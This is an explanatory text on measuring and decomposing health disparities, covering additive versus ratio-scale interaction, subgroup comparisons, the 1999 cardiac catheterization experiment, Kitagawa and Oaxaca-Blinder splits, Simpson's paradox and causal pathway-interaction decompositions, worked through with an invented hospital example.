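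So even with 5,000 patients, the director cannot show on either scale that the gap varies with age, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes far more data than detecting a single gap. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, both p-values would be below 0.002, but one test would show a larger gap among older patients and the other a larger gap among younger patients.

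### What a logistic product term leaves out

Most researchers use the logistic version. Additive models that include other variables, such as income or severity, can predict risks below 0% or above 100%, and the software may fail to fit them. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, and standard software reports its product term automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, 61% of which assessed interaction or effect modification. Only one reported a measure of it on the additive scale.

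The logistic product term does not test additive interaction. Suppose the death rates were 2% and 4% among younger patients, as before, but 10% and 18.5% among older ones. The odds ratio is 2.04 in both age bands, so $\gamma_3$ is zero, and an analyst would correctly report no interaction on the odds scale, however many patients were in the data. But the gap is 2 percentage points among younger patients and 8.5 among older ones. A director who read "no interaction" as "no difference between age bands" would be seriously mistaken.

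One solution is to compute a measure of additive interaction from the ratios. The *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, is

$$\text{RERI} = RR_{11} - RR_{10} - RR_{01} + 1.$$

Each term is a risk ratio relative to younger majority patients. In the original table, $RR_{10}$ is 2 for younger minority patients, $RR_{01}$ is 5 for older majority patients and $RR_{11}$ is 7 for older minority patients. The RERI is therefore 7 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 1. This means the interaction adds a risk equal to the baseline risk of 2%, which matches the 2 points found for $\alpha_3$. The RERI is positive when the gap in percentage points is larger among older patients, and zero when the gap is the same in both age groups.

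The size of the RERI is harder to interpret than its sign. VanderWeele and Knol construct an example in which the interaction adds 2 points of risk for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because women start from a lower risk.

Researchers often put odds ratios from a logistic regression into the formula, which works well if the outcome is rare in every subgroup. Deaths among the hospital's older patients are too common for this, so using odds ratios gives a RERI of 1.5 instead of 1. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) suggest the linear risk model as a simple alternative when the software can fit it.

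### Which scale to report

The main argument for the additive scale is that it shows how many people an intervention would help. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a scarce drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. The ratio is larger for the first genotype (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra patients with that genotype and five with the other. Similarly, the director would prevent four deaths by removing the excess risk for 100 older minority patients and two by removing it for 100 younger ones.

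The 2007 STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting observational studies, described a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao, 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*).

Defenders of ratios reply that relative effects tend to be more stable. VanderWeele and Knol cite a comparison of 125 meta-analyses, 107 of which showed stronger evidence of heterogeneity for risk differences than for odds ratios. If ratios are usually constant, a ratio that varies across subgroups suggests that something unusual is happening in one of them, while a difference that varies may only reflect that older people die more often. VanderWeele and Knol are cautious about this because tests on the two scales may differ in power.

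The argument from scarce doses also applies imperfectly to disparities. A trial can measure a drug's effect in each subgroup, but no programme removes the effect of ethnicity. A programme to speed up sepsis treatment would prevent the most deaths where late treatment is common, which may not be where the gap between the groups is largest.

Still, the additive scale seems the better default for a hospital deciding where to look first. Kowall and colleagues, like VanderWeele and Knol, recommend reporting results on both scales. Publishing the death rate in each of the four cells is even more useful, because readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

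Neither scale identifies unfair treatment. If doctors delayed intensive care equally for minority patients of all ages, the delay would probably kill more of the older ones, who are frailer. The mortality gap in percentage points would then be larger among older patients, even though doctors had discriminated equally at every age.

### Gaps that change direction

Sometimes an effect is harmful in one subgroup and beneficial in another. Statisticians call this a *qualitative interaction*, and it doesn't depend on the scale, because the difference is above 0 exactly when the ratio is above 1. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon proposed a test for it in 1985. Their example, which VanderWeele and Knol retell, was a trial of two breast cancer treatments, one of which included tamoxifen. After three years, more patients were free of disease with tamoxifen in every subgroup except patients under 50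 with low progesterone receptor levels, among whom more were free of disease without it.

Such a reversal matters even when money is unlimited, because the best treatment then differs between patients. A disparity that reversed would also be evidence against any explanation that predicts worse outcomes for minority patients in every subgroup.

An ordinary interaction test cannot establish that two effects run in opposite directions, because it tests only whether they differ. To establish a reversal between two subgroups at the 5% level, Gail and Simon's test requires the estimates to have opposite signs and each to be at least about 1.64 standard errors from zero.

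A trial in intensive care shows how much stricter this is. In *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data to identify heterogeneous treatment effects*, Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a trial comparing vasopressin with norepinephrine, two drugs that raise blood pressure, in 408 patients with septic shock. They tested a logistic product term for each of many characteristics, and the term for blood potassium had a p-value of 0.0004. Among patients with high potassium, survival was 25.7 percentage points lower with vasopressin, with an interval from 14.6 to 36.8 points lower. Among the rest, it was 6.9 points higher, but the interval ran from 3.2 points lower to 16.9 higher.

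That is good evidence that vasopressin's effect varies with potassium, but weak evidence that it helps anyone, since 6.9 points is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Van Vogt and colleagues also used the same patients to choose the potassium threshold and estimate the effects on either side of it, and they warn that their intervals may be too narrow.

### "Significant" in one subgroup only

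A common shortcut is to test the gap separately in each subgroup and compare which gaps are significant, but this does not test whether the gaps differ from each other. Suppose the director finds a gap of 4 points among emergency patients and 2.5 points among planned-surgery patients, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The first gap is significant (p = 0.008) and the second is not (p = 0.10), but these results do not show that the problem is confined to emergencies.

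But the two gaps differ by only 1.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is 2.1 points because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. The p-value for the difference is 0.48, so the data are quite compatible with the same gap in both places.

The shortcut is especially misleading when subgroups differ in size. If the true gap were 4 points in every subgroup, a hospital with many emergency patients and few surgical ones would often find it statistically significant only among the emergency patients. If the hospital acted on that result, it would neglect the surgical patients because there were too few of them to detect the gap reliably.

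Comparing confidence intervals by eye can cause the opposite mistake. Gaps of 1 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 1.5, have 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly, but the difference between them is significant (p = 0.02). The only reliable approach is to estimate the difference between the gaps and report its confidence interval.

### Effect modification and causal interaction

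Even a clear interaction does not show that the characteristic defining the subgroups is responsible for it. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, a drug might work better in people with one hair colour because hair colour is associated with a gene that affects how the drug works. Doctors could use hair colour to decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect.

Effect modification (another name for effect heterogeneity) differs from *causal interaction*, which is a claim about what would happen if someone changed both factors. The same product term can represent either, depending on which confounders the analyst has addressed. Effect modification requires addressing only the confounders of the main factor and the outcome, while causal interaction also requires addressing those of the subgroup characteristic and the outcome.

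Suppose the hospital's gap really is larger among emergency patients. To decide where to send a team to review care, the director only needs to know about effect modification. A plan to shrink the gap by booking more patients for planned admission depends on causal interaction. Emergency patients may be sicker, and their sickness, rather than the type of admission, may widen the gap. Booking equally sick patients in advance might then not shrink it.

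VanderWeele and Knol make the same point about a randomized housing programme for homeless adults. If the programme prevented more hospital stays among people with jobs, its managers could reasonably direct it to those people, but they could not assume that finding jobs for the others would make it work better, since employment might only be a sign of better mental health.

### The cardiac catheterization experiment

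In an experiment on doctors' decisions, researchers can randomize both factors, such as a patient's race and sex. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, did this with 720 primary care doctors at two professional meetings. Each doctor watched a recorded interview with a patient who had chest pain. Eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70), wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the level of coronary risk and the result of a stress test, which made 144 versions. A computer assigned each doctor one version at random.

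The doctors then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. They referred most patients:

| | White | Black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Women | 90.6% | 78.8% | 84.7% |
| Average | 90.6% | 84.7% | |

Schulman and colleagues published the averages but not the rates for the four categories of patient. Readers could work out that the rate for Black women was about 78.8%, because 180 doctors saw each category and the published odds ratios were 1.0 for both Black men and White women compared with White men.

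The article's abstract first reported, as separate findings, that women had 0.6 times the odds of referral that men had and that Black patients had 0.6 times the odds that White patients had. It concluded that race and sex "independently influence" how doctors manage chest pain. But there was no race gap among men and no sex gap among White patients. Doctors referred about 142 of 180 Black women and about 163 of 180 patients in each of the other three groups. The same shortfall of 21 referrals among Black women produced both the "race effect" and the "sex effect".

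Across an equal mix of men and women, the referral rate was 5.9 percentage points lower for Black patients. That average is correct, but it describes neither sex, because the estimated gap was zero for men and 11.8 points for women.

The odds ratios then made the result look much larger to the public. Journalists took the odds ratio of 0.6 to mean that Black people and women were 40% less likely to get a referral. When an outcome is as common as this one, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of the rates. The referral rates were 84.7% and 90.6%, a ratio of 0.93, so the probability of referral was about 7% lower. For Black women the odds ratio was 0.4, but they were about 13% less likely to get a referral than the other patients. PR News' *Media needs better clarification of controversial medical research* reports that even the Surgeon General made the same mistake as the journalists.

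Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a critique in the same journal that July. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they objected to the exaggeration of the effect, the comparison of all Black with all White patients when the only difference was for Black women, and the assumption that catheterization was always the best care. California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated* reports that Schulman's team accepted that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and that the journal's editors took responsibility for the media's overinterpretation.

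The critics were right about the reporting, but their own claim that only Black women were affected is less certain than it sounds. Schulman and colleagues tested the interaction between race and sex and got a p-value of 0.06. They also noted that Black women were the only patients significantly less likely than White men to get a referral, but that is only a comparison of significance levels. The estimate for Black men was imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.5 to 2.1. This corresponds to a referral rate from about 8 percentage points below that of White men to about 5 points above it, a range that includes a gap as large as the average race effect.

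The choice of scale affects this test too. With counts reconstructed from the referral rates, and without the adjustments in the published analysis, a Wald test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for differences and 0.05 for odds ratios. Someone who treats 0.05 as a strict boundary could therefore reach different conclusions from the same doctors' decisions, depending on the scale. But the estimated gap is larger among women on any scale, because it is zero among men and 11.8 points among women. On balance, the best reading of the data is that the effect is concentrated on Black women, though the support for this is only moderate.

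The study also used only two actors to play Black women, one aged 55 and one aged 70. Something about either of them, such as her manner or voice, could have affected the doctors, much as the name "Greg Baker" seems to have affected Gemma 3. Schulman and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the patients' personalities, and accounting for these ratings did not change the main results. But ratings cannot capture everything about a person. Using more actors might have solved this problem, while using more doctors would not have.

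The critics' point about the best care is harder to settle, because the experiment does not show whether the doctors referred too few Black women or too many other patients. But all the patients had abnormal stress tests, and doctors referred Black women less often than other patients with the same results. That difference needs an explanation whether or not catheterization was the right choice. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists similarly told a newspaper at the time that the disparity for Black women mattered however anyone reported it.

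## What it means for a subgroup to account for a disparity

In the catheterization experiment, only Black women had an estimated shortfall in referrals, so it is natural to say that they "drove" the race gap. With most disparities that word is ambiguous, because the subgroup where the gap is widest, the one where most of the total gap arises, and the one where a change in care would close most of it can be three different subgroups.

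Suppose the director sorts the hospital's 340 deaths by how patients came to be admitted:

| Route | Minority deaths | Majority deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers from other hospitals | 8 of 50 (16%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 10 points |
| Emergencies | 78 of 600 (13%) | 198 of 1,800 (11%) | 2 points |
| Planned admissions | 14 of 350 (4%) | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 3 points |
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 240 of 4,000 (6%) | 4 points |

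The gap is widest among transfers, at 10 points, but only 5% of minority patients are transfers, so their gap adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points to the total. 60% of minority patients are emergencies, and their 2-point gap adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. Planned admissions add 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points.

Where a change in care would close most of the gap depends on what the hospital can do. Suppose it can afford one of three programmes:

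- Finding beds faster for minority transfers would lower their death rate by 5 points and the total gap by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points.
- Treating all emergencies earlier would lower the death rate by 2 points in both groups. The total gap would shrink by (0.6 × 2) − (0.45 × 2) = 0.3 points, because more of the minority patients are emergencies.
- Heart checks before planned surgery, which minority patients often miss, would lower their death rate from 4% to 2% and the total gap by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points.

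The heart checks would close most of the gap but save only seven patients a year. Earlier emergency treatment would save 48, including 36 majority patients. A director should therefore choose the heart checks if the goal is to close the gap, and earlier treatment if the goal is to prevent deaths.

These figures depend on how well each programme works, so they can't be calculated from the death counts. *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates* reports an estimate of this kind from real data, for 10,758 Black patients with COVID-19 covered by Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Of these patients, 13.48% died in hospital within 30 days or went to a hospice. In a simulation that spread them across hospitals in the same way as White patients, the figure fell to 12.23%. This estimate is causal only if the differences in deaths between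 hospitals were due to the hospitals themselves and not to unrecorded differences between their patients.

### Splitting the total gap

The three subgroup gaps contribute 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.05 = 2.75 points of the 4-point disparity. The other 1.25 points come from the mix of patients, because a larger share of minority patients are emergency patients, who die more often in both groups.

For each subgroup $s$, let $p_s$ be its share of minority patients and $q_s$ its share of majority patients, and let $a_s$ and $b_s$ be the minority and majority death rates. The total gap is $\sum p_s a_s - \sum q_s b_s$. Subtracting and adding $\sum p_s b_s$ gives

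$$\sum_s p_s a_s - \sum_s q_s b_s = \underbrace{\sum_s p_s (a_s - b_s)}_{\text{within-subgroup part}} + \underbrace{\sum_s b_s (p_s - q_s)}_{\text{composition part}}.$$

The added quantity, 7.25%, is the death rate minority patients would have if they kept their own routes of admission but died at the majority's rate on each route. The within-subgroup part of the disparity is 10 − 7.25 = 2.75 percentage points, and the composition part is 7.25 − 6 = 1.25 percentage points.

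We can divide the within-subgroup part among the subgroups, but not the composition part, because each subgroup's contribution would depend on the baseline for death rates. By the formula, planned admissions contribute 1 × (0.35 − 0.45) = −0.1 points to the composition part. If the director instead measures each death rate relative to the majority average of 6%, they contribute (1 − 6) × (0.35 − 0.45) = +0.5 points. The composition part still totals 1.25 points because the differences in shares add up to zero.

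The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a regression version to study wages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods are identical when the outcome is binary, all the characteristics are categories and the regressions are linear. With a list of characteristics $Z$, such as age and severity, and a separate regression for each group, the split is

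$$\bar Y_a - \bar Y_b = \underbrace{(\bar Z_a - \bar Z_b)^\top \beta_b}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + \bar Z_a^\top(\beta_a - \beta_b)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

Here $a$ marks the minority and $b$ the majority, bars mark averages, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each regression's intercept and slopes.

Oaxaca originally interpreted the difference in coefficients as discrimination, but this "unexplained" part also contains the influence of anything the analyst did not record, as *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, acknowledges. The "explained" part, which comes from differences in composition, can also reflect discrimination, for example if minority patients arrive as emergencies because family doctors turned them away.

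The algebra is the same as in the earlier split of a disparity into an effect and a confounded part. But the within-subgroup part equals the effect of ethnicity only if the subgroups capture all the confounding and ethnicity doesn't influence which subgroup a patient is in. Ethnicity probably does influence the route of admission, so we need a causal model to separate the direct, indirect and confounded parts. Jackson and VanderWeele show that, under certain conditions, their method of equalizing a characteristic such as income is a causal version of the Oaxaca–Blinder split.

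### The choice of reference group

The split above weights the subgroup gaps by the minority's shares. Weighting them by the majority's shares is equally valid algebra:

| Weights for the subgroup gaps | Transfers | Emergencies | Planned | Within-subgroup part | Composition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shares | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Majority shares | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

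Emergencies contribute most with the minority's weights, and planned admissions contribute most with the majority's. The within-subgroup parts differ by

$$\sum_s (p_s - q_s)(a_s - b_s) = -0.5 \text{ points}.$$

This term is an interaction between the difference in mix and the difference in death rates. Some versions of the method report it separately, including the one in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). If the gap is the same in every subgroup on the additive scale, the term is zero and the choice of reference group does not affect the split. The split is ambiguous only when the gap varies across subgroups, which is also when people most want to know which subgroup accounts for it.

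Two hypothetical reforms illustrate the ambiguity. One gives minority patients the majority's mix of admissions, and the other gives them the majority's death rate on each route. Together they remove the whole 4-point disparity. Changing the mix removes 0.75 points if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second.

Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the two sets of weights, which gives 3 points and 1 point here. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists other options, such as weighting by group size or taking coefficients from a pooled regression. Each produces a single answer only because it adopts another convention.

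The choice of reference group can change the sign of a part. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, split the difference in hospital mortality between men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. Changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant.

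In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission explained +2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men as the reference group. In the regressions, several admission measurements were associated with higher mortality in women but lower mortality in men. The standard errors of the two estimates were 0.7 and 1.1 points respectively, so only the first is clearly different from zero, which weakens the example.

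Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions, which is good advice. In the invented hospital, the two versions seem to answer distinct policy questions, though Quintero and colleagues doubt that the versions differ in this way. A director who cannot change how patients arrive should use the minority's shares, which are based on deaths among the hospital's actual patients. The majority's shares are better for a health authority about to equalize access, because they show that 3.25 points would remain afterwards.

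### When every subgroup gap runs against the total

If the composition part is large enough and has the opposite sign, it can hide or reverse gaps that exist in every subgroup. This is called *Simpson's paradox*.

American COVID-19 data from June 2020 come close to a complete reversal. Mackenzie (2020), in *Race, COVID Mortality, and Simpson’s Paradox*, noticed that White people who were not Hispanic made up 35.4% of diagnosed cases but 49.5% of deaths. These shares imply that they died about 1.8 times as often per diagnosed case as everyone else. Yet in every age band except 0–4 they made up a smaller share of deaths than of cases. At ages 65–74, for example, they were 45.9% of cases and 40.8% of deaths. The explanation is age, since 9% of White Americans were over 75, compared with 4% of Black and 3% of Hispanic Americans. (The data are rough, because 51% of the cases and 19% of the deaths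 had no race or ethnicity recorded.)

Differences in the groups' makeup, such as age, usually only shrink the measured gap. *Actual Racial/Ethnic Disparities in COVID-19 Mortality* found that, in 35 US states, ratios of crude death rates substantially understated the difference between Black and White people compared with ratios of age-adjusted rates.

No one can decide from the statistics alone whether to act on the total or the subgroup figures. Weinberger (2023) explains why in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, using Simpson's 1951 example. Half the treated patients recover (20 of 40), as do half the untreated (6 of 12). But treated men recover more often than untreated men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7), and the same is true of women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5).

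If sex is a confounder, the analyst should average the subgroup recovery rates using the proportions of men and women among all 52 patients. That gives recovery rates of 51.0% with treatment and 46.6% without, an effect of 4.4 percentage points. If the subgroups instead reflect a mediator, such as the level of a blood chemical that the treatment changes, the analyst should not split by them. The same counts would then give a total effect of zero, assuming no other confounding. Weinberger adds that when the treatment does not affect the subgroup variable, a real effect cannot be positive overall and negative in every subgroup.

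The right comparison for a disparity depends on the question being asked as well as on the causal diagram. Mackenzie treats age as a mediator, because race affects a person's chances of reaching 75. The crude figures, in which being White looks dangerous, would then give the total effect. But part of the apparent protection for other people comes from dying of something else before they are old enough to be at high risk from COVID-19, and no health policy should count that as a benefit. Mackenzie therefore compares people of the same age, which seems right. He also takes the remaining gap as evidence of discrimination, but these data don't support that inference, because people of the same age may still differ in chronic illness or in how sick they were before they were tested.

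A case from university admissions shows that both figures can be useful. *Causal Confirmation Measures* recounts that in 1973 the graduate school at Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, although most departments accepted women at a higher rate than men. An investigation of the departments' decisions should compare applicants within departments, but explaining why women received fewer places also requires explaining why they applied where they did.

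### Comparing many places at once

A health system with many hospitals may want to know whether hospitals serve some groups worse than others or the groups go to different hospitals. Averaging the gaps could hide both problems, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. *Causal variance decompositions for institutional comparisons in healthcare* (2019) avoids this by squaring the differences between hospitals. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to differences between groups.

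The simplest case has two hospitals and patients of the same age and cancer stage. For each group, let $\pi$ be the share treated at the first hospital, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which going there, instead of to the second, changes the chance of getting a certain treatment. The variance between hospitals within a group is $w\delta^2$, where $w = \pi(1-\pi)$. Its average over the groups is

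$$E[w\delta^2] = \underbrace{E[w]\,(E[\delta])^2}_{\text{average hospital effect}} + \underbrace{E[w]\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}_{\text{unequal effects}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\delta^2)}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

The covariance is negative when the choice of hospital matters most for groups concentrated in one hospital. A separate component measures unequal access, the variance that arises because groups go to different hospitals.

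Squaring the differences stops them from cancelling, but it also removes their direction. Suppose the first hospital raises the chance of treatment by 30 points for minority patients and 10 for majority patients, the two groups are equal in size, and half of the majority patients go there. All four components are the same whether 10% or 90% of minority patients go there. A health authority would need the underlying rates to tell whether the hospital that helps minority patients most sees few of them or nearly all of them.

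Yu and colleagues applied the method to 8,072 American women with cervical cancer in four racial and ethnic groups. The outcome was whether a woman received brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body, or only external radiation. The data did not identify hospitals, so the "care settings" were the 11 cancer registry areas where the women lived. The table gives each component as a percentage of the total variance, using four statistical models for the outcome.

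| Component | Fixed-effects regression | Mixed-effects regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average area effect | 4.79 | 4.06 | 3.25 | 3.92 |
| Unequal effects | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Unequal access | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Covariance | −1.19 | −0.26 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Most of the remaining variance was among women in the same area and group who had the same age, stage and year of diagnosis. Differences that account for a small percentage of the variance can still matter. In the invented hospital, for example, a 4-point gap in mortality accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in deaths. The square roots of the variances give typical deviations in the chance of brachytherapy of about 9 to 11 percentage points for the area effects and about 2 points for unequal access.

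The finding that where a woman lived mattered is fairly solid, since it holds in all four models. The estimate of unequal effects is unreliable because it varies more than eightyfold between models. In simulations, the fixed-effects model overestimated this component in small samples, while the mixed-effects model, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, underestimated it, as did the two machine-learning methods. The true value may therefore lie between the two regression estimates, but the data are insufficient to confirm this.

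Interpreting the area effects as causal also requires that women in different areas be comparable after accounting for group, age, stage, year of diagnosis, income, marital status and metropolitan residence. Every kind of patient must have some chance of living in every area. The group comparisons are only associations, because Yu and colleagues define no potential outcomes for changing a woman's race. They treated age, stage and year of diagnosis as allowable, but not income, marital status or metropolitan residence. Treating stage as allowable is the most debatable of these choices, because a late diagnosis can result from poor access to care.

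## Interactions between causal pathways

Splitting a disparity by subgroup shows which patients account for it, but not how ethnicity affects their outcomes. The direct, indirect and confounded pathways of the standard fairness model can strengthen or weaken each other. Suppose a hospital is slow to treat minority patients, who are also more likely to arrive severely ill. Delay does the most harm to severely ill patients, so solving either problem would reduce the harm from the other. Plečko developed tests for such *pathway interactions* in 2024.

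### Three routes in the invented hospital

Suppose the risks below produce the death rates that the director found for younger and older patients. Age is the only confounder, and severity on arrival is the only mediator.

| Age | Severely ill on arrival, majority / minority | Risk of death if not severely ill, both groups | Risk of death if severely ill, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10% / 20% | 1% | 11% / 16% |
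| 65 or over | 20% / 30% | 5% | 30% / 35% |

These risks give the same death rates as before: 2% and 4% among younger patients, and 10% and 14% among older ones. Being in the minority adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for severely ill patients and nothing for anyone else. As before, 50% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients are 65 or over.

Write $W$ for severity, $W_0$ for the severity a patient would have as a member of the majority, and $W_1$ for the severity the same patient would have as a member of the minority. Then $Y_{1,W_0}$ is the outcome of a patient who experiences the direct effect of being in the minority but arrives only as ill as a member of the majority would have. No real patient is in this position, but under assumptions an analyst can estimate the average outcome. The decomposition needs six such averages:

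| Average | Patients | Ethnicity on the direct route | Severity as for | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E[Y_0 \mid X=0]$ | Majority | Majority | Majority | 6% |
| $E[Y_{1,W_0} \mid X=0]$ | Majority | Minority | Majority | 6.75% |
| $E[Y_{0,W_1} \mid X=0]$ | Majority | Majority | Minority | 7.75% |
| $E[Y_1 \mid X=0]$ | Majority | Minority | Minority | 9% |
| $E[Y_0 \mid X=1]$ | Minority | Majority | Majority | 6.8% |
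| $E[Y_1 \mid X=1]$ | Minority | Minority | Minority | 10% |

### Why older decompositions run in reverse

In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim split a disparity into three parts:

$$E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0] = \underbrace{E[Y_{1,W_0} - Y_0 \mid X=0]}_{\text{direct}} - \underbrace{E[Y_{1,W_0} - Y_1 \mid X=0]}_{\text{indirect, reversed}} - \underbrace{\big(E[Y_1 \mid X=0] - E[Y_1 \mid X=1]\big)}_{\text{confounded, reversed}}$$

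- The direct part changes majority patients' ethnicity on the direct route only, keeping their severity the same. It is 6.75 − 6 = 0.75 points.
- The indirect part changes severity from the minority level back to the majority level, with ethnicity on the direct route already set to minority. It is 6.75 − 9 = −2.25 points.
- The confounded part compares the two groups as if everyone belonged to the minority, so that only their ages differ. It is 9 − 10 = −1 point.

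The disparity is therefore 0.75 + 2.25 + 1 = 4 points. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) applies this version to school results, and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to text-generating models.

The direct part goes from majority to minority, while the other two go from minority to majority and are then subtracted. Critics have long found this awkward. The two causal parts would not add up if both started from the majority's situation, although that would seem more natural. Changing only the direct route adds 0.75 points and changing only severity adds 7.75 − 6 = 1.75 points, for a total of 2.5, whereas changing both adds 3.

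Tyler VanderWeele showed that interaction is the reason. The extra 10% of patients who arrive severely ill also face the extra 5-point risk, which adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The reversed formula includes this amount in the indirect part without listing it separately. According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, traditional mediation methods assume no such interaction.

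*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an extreme example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the drug's whole benefit comes from the interaction.

### The two interaction terms

Plečko defines the *direct–indirect interaction* as

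$$E[(Y_{1,W_1} - Y_{0,W_1}) - (Y_{1,W_0} - Y_{0,W_0}) \mid X=0].$$

This is the direct effect when patients arrive as ill as minority patients would, minus the direct effect when they arrive as ill as majority patients would. In the hospital it is (9 − 7.75) − (6.75 − 6) = 0.5 points. It has the same form as the "mediated interaction" in VanderWeele's four-part method, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out.

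The *total–confounded interaction* is

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X=1] - E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X=0].$$

This term is the total effect of ethnicity among minority patients minus the total effect among majority patients, or (10 − 6.8) − (9 − 6) = 0.2 points. The two effects differ here because more of the minority patients are old and the effect is larger at older ages. When age is the only confounder, this is the same calculation as the interaction between age mix and death rates that makes Kitagawa's split depend on the reference group.

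Plečko's Theorem 1 combines these terms with the direct, indirect and confounded parts, all of which now go from majority to minority:

| Part | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $E[Y_{1,W_0} - Y_0 \mid X=0]$ | 0.75 |
| Indirect | $E[Y_{0,W_1} - Y_0 \mid X=0]$ | 1.75 |
| Direct–indirect interaction | as above | 0.50 |
| Confounded | $E[Y_0 \mid X=1] - E[Y_0 \mid X=0]$ | 0.80 |
| Total–confounded interaction | as above | 0.20 |
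| Disparity | $E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0]$ | 4.00 |

All five parts are differences in risk, though Plečko also gives versions for the logarithms of risks and odds.

A second theorem splits the total–confounded interaction further, into three components. The direct effect is 0.05 points larger among minority patients than among majority patients, and the indirect effect is 0.15 points larger. The third component, a three-way interaction, is zero here.

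The direct effect is larger among older patients (1 point) than among younger ones (0.5 points) only because more of the older patients arrive severely ill. The 0.05 points are therefore easy to misread as a sign that the hospital treats older minority patients worse than younger ones. Plečko gives an abstract example of the same problem, in which the direct effect varies with a confounder only because the confounder affects the mediator.

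### The testing procedure

Plečko's Algorithm 1 uses the data to decide which interaction terms to report:

1. Estimate the direct–indirect and total–confounded interactions, each with a 95% confidence interval.
2. Test each against zero.
3. Keep any term that differs significantly from zero and drop the others. The direct, indirect and confounded parts always stay.

The result is one of four decompositions, each with three to five parts. Plečko argues that dropping terms makes a decomposition easier to interpret.

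A significant direct–indirect interaction also implies that the direct effect varies with the mediator. The director could therefore compare the groups at each level of severity, and would find a gap of 5 points among severely ill patients and no gap among the rest.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

Each of the six averages comes from one formula:

$$E[Y_{x,W_{x'}} \mid X=x''] = \sum_{z,w} E[Y \mid X=x, Z=z, W=w]\; P(W=w \mid X=x', Z=z)\; P(Z=z \mid X=x'').$$

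It takes the risk of death from group $x$, the distribution of severity from group $x'$ and the distribution of ages from group $x''$. For example, $E[Y_{1,W_0} \mid X=0]$ combines the minority's risks with the majority's severity and ages:

$$0.5\,(0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 16\%) + 0.5\,(0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 35\%) = 6.75\%.$$

The formula is correct only if the causal diagram is. In particular, no unmeasured variable may confound the relationships between ethnicity, severity and death once the analyst accounts for age. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that patients of both groups occur at every combination of age and severity. Plečko and colleagues write this condition as

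$$\delta < P(X=1 \mid Z=z, W=w) < 1-\delta \quad \text{for some } \delta > 0.$$

Overlap is harder to achieve here than in an ordinary comparison of groups of the same age, because the groups must also overlap in severity. According to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), researchers have paid too little attention to this.

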